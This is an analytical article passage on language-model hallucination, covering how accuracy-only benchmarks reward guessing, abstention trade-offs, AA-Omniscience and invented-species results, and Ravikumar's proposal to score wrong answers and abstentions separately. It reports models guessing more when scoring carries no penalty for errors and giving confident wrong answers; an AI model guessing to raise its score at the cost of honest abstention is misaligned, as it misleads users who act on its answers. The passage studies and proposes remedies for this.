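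Instructions can still change a model's behaviour a great deal. When the instructions didn't mention scoring, GPT-5-mini answered 16.0 per cent of the questions correctly and 20.8 per cent wrongly, and gave no answer to the rest. When the instructions said that only correct answers earned credit and errors carried no penalty, correct answers rose to 21.8 per cent and wrong answers to 76.7 per cent.

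These experiments support the claim that accuracy scores reward guessing. They don't show how much of the guessing in released models comes from that reward. Measuring that would require training otherwise similar models under different scoring rules. The paper doesn't report such a comparison, although three of its four researchers work or have worked at OpenAI, where they could learn how developers choose models.

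### Whether hallucination is inevitable

In a September 2025 post on OpenAI's website, Kalai and colleagues reject the claim that hallucinations are inevitable, arguing that a language model can abstain when it is uncertain. They do consider 100 per cent accuracy unattainable, because some questions have no answer that anyone could determine.

OpenAI's post describes hallucinations as a fundamental challenge for all large language models, but it doesn't say that they can never be eliminated. A model that abstains on every question it can't answer would have an accuracy below 100 per cent and no hallucinations. Some press coverage confused imperfect accuracy with unavoidable hallucination. TechCrunch's *Are bad incentives to blame for AI hallucinations?*, for example, reported that OpenAI had acknowledged that hallucinations will never disappear completely.

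This position is compatible with the theorem of Bastounis and colleagues, which applies only to systems that always answer. However, abstaining prevents all errors only if the model abstains whenever it is less than certain. A well-calibrated model that answers whenever it is at least 75 per cent sure will still be wrong on up to a quarter of the questions it answers. Developers have to decide how many correct answers to lose in order to avoid the remaining errors.

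Kalai and colleagues also point out that a small model may recognise its limits more easily. A model with no ability in Māori can decline every question in the language, whereas a model with some ability has to judge each answer.

### Error and abstention rates in 2026

Measuring this trade-off requires a test that counts wrong answers and abstentions separately. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, does this in AA-Omniscience, a set of difficult factual questions from several professional fields. Its main index is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so it runs from −100 to 100. Abstaining neither adds nor subtracts points, so a program that always abstained would score 0.

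Few models did better than that program at first. Soon after the benchmark's launch in November 2025, The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reported that only 4 of 40 models had a positive score, with Gemini 3 Pro leading at 13. In early September 2026, Artificial Analysis ranked GPT-6 Astra first at 44. By October, it listed Gemini 4 Carbon at 54, Claude Opus 5.5 at 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 at 46.

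The index and the accuracy together determine how many answers were wrong. The table gives percentages for three models, with the third and fourth columns worked out by subtraction. The accuracy figure for Gemini 3.1 Pro is from March 2026.

| Model and date | Correct | Wrong | No definite answer | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | 57 | 37 | 6 | 20 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, April 2026 | 55 | 22 | 23 | 33 |
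| Claude Fable 5.1, October 2026 | 68 | 22 | 10 | 46 |

Artificial Analysis ranked GPT-5.5 first for accuracy in April, but per hundred questions the model gave only 2 more correct answers than Gemini 3.1 Pro and about 15 more wrong ones. A user who can easily check answers might prefer GPT-5.5, while someone who acts on them unchecked would probably want Gemini 3.1 Pro, which abstains more.

A model can improve without moving along this trade-off between coverage and errors. Claude Fable 5.1 was wrong about as often as Gemini 3.1 Pro but answered 13 more questions per hundred correctly. We would expect this from the statistical account, since knowing more facts raises coverage without adding errors.

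Artificial Analysis also publishes a *hallucination rate*, the share of wrong answers among the questions a model failed to answer correctly. The lowest rate it listed in September was 1 per cent, for MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model. This fits the point about Māori, but the rate alone is a poor guide to usefulness, since a program that always abstained would score a perfect 0.

Questions about invented species test whether a model abstains, separately from how much it knows. *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment* gave 57 models 200 made-up species names and asked them to group each species by how well known it was. The prompt allowed "NA" for unknown species. Of the 11,399 replies, 66 per cent correctly answered "NA" and 33.6 per cent assigned the species to a group. Error rates for individual models ran from 0.5 per cent for GPT-5-nano to 92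 per cent for Llama-3.2-3B-instruct. The larger GPT-5 had an error rate of 2.5 per cent.

All the models received the same names and the same permission to abstain, so a limit that applies to every algorithm can't explain why their results varied so widely. The test's obvious weakness is that "NA" is always the right answer. It shows whether a model recognises an unfamiliar name, but not whether the model also abstains on species it ought to know.

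### From the paradox to new scoring rules

Ravikumar combines the theorem of Bastounis and colleagues with two experimental findings to argue for changes in how benchmarks score models. Yin and colleagues found that training models to reason by rewarding correct final answers made them more likely to call software tools that weren't available, even when the training used only maths problems. Suleymanov and colleagues asked models to revise passages that revealed sensitive information, and found that large models rewrote the passages while small ones mostly cut them. Ravikumar thinks all three results suggest that models lack the same ability, to abstain when an answer isn't warranted.

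He doesn't claim they have the same cause, and he declines to apply the theorem directly to language models. He also distinguishes the theorem's "I don't know" function from developers' practical methods, such as abstaining when a model's confidence is low.

His proposal has four parts:

- Benchmarks should score correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions separately.
- Papers should report how often each model abstains.
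- Test designers should mark questions for which abstaining is the right response, such as asking for the current time without access to a clock.
- Reports should include measures of calibration.

To show the effect, Ravikumar rescored published SimpleQA results for eight models from 2024, subtracting one point for each wrong answer. GPT-4o fell from second place on accuracy to sixth, with 38.2 per cent correct and 60.8 per cent wrong. Claude 3 Haiku, which attempted only about a quarter of the questions, finished ahead of it. All eight scored below zero, and the best, o1-preview, scored −5.4. The four models that Kalai and colleagues tested on the same benchmark in February 2026 all scored above zero under this rule even without the safeguard, from 2 for Grok 4 to 43 for Gemini 3 Pro.

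The case for separate scores is good even without the theorem. Ravikumar makes the stronger claim that benchmarks must be reformed to close the gap the theorem identifies. He concedes that training for honesty has already made deployed models abstain more appropriately without such a reform, but conjectures that this training doesn't help when a model is confident in a wrong answer. He would withdraw the claim if post-training alone brought the remaining error on a suitable abstention benchmark below 10 per cent. Several models in the species test are already well below that figure, though their developers may have used other methods too. Invented species are also a much narrower test than the one he has in mind.

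Even a failure on that benchmark would not show that scoring rules are related to the theorem. A developer can add Bastounis and colleagues' abstaining program for the dosage problem to a chatbot however leaderboards are scored, and changing the scoring cannot make a program possible if the theorem rules it out.
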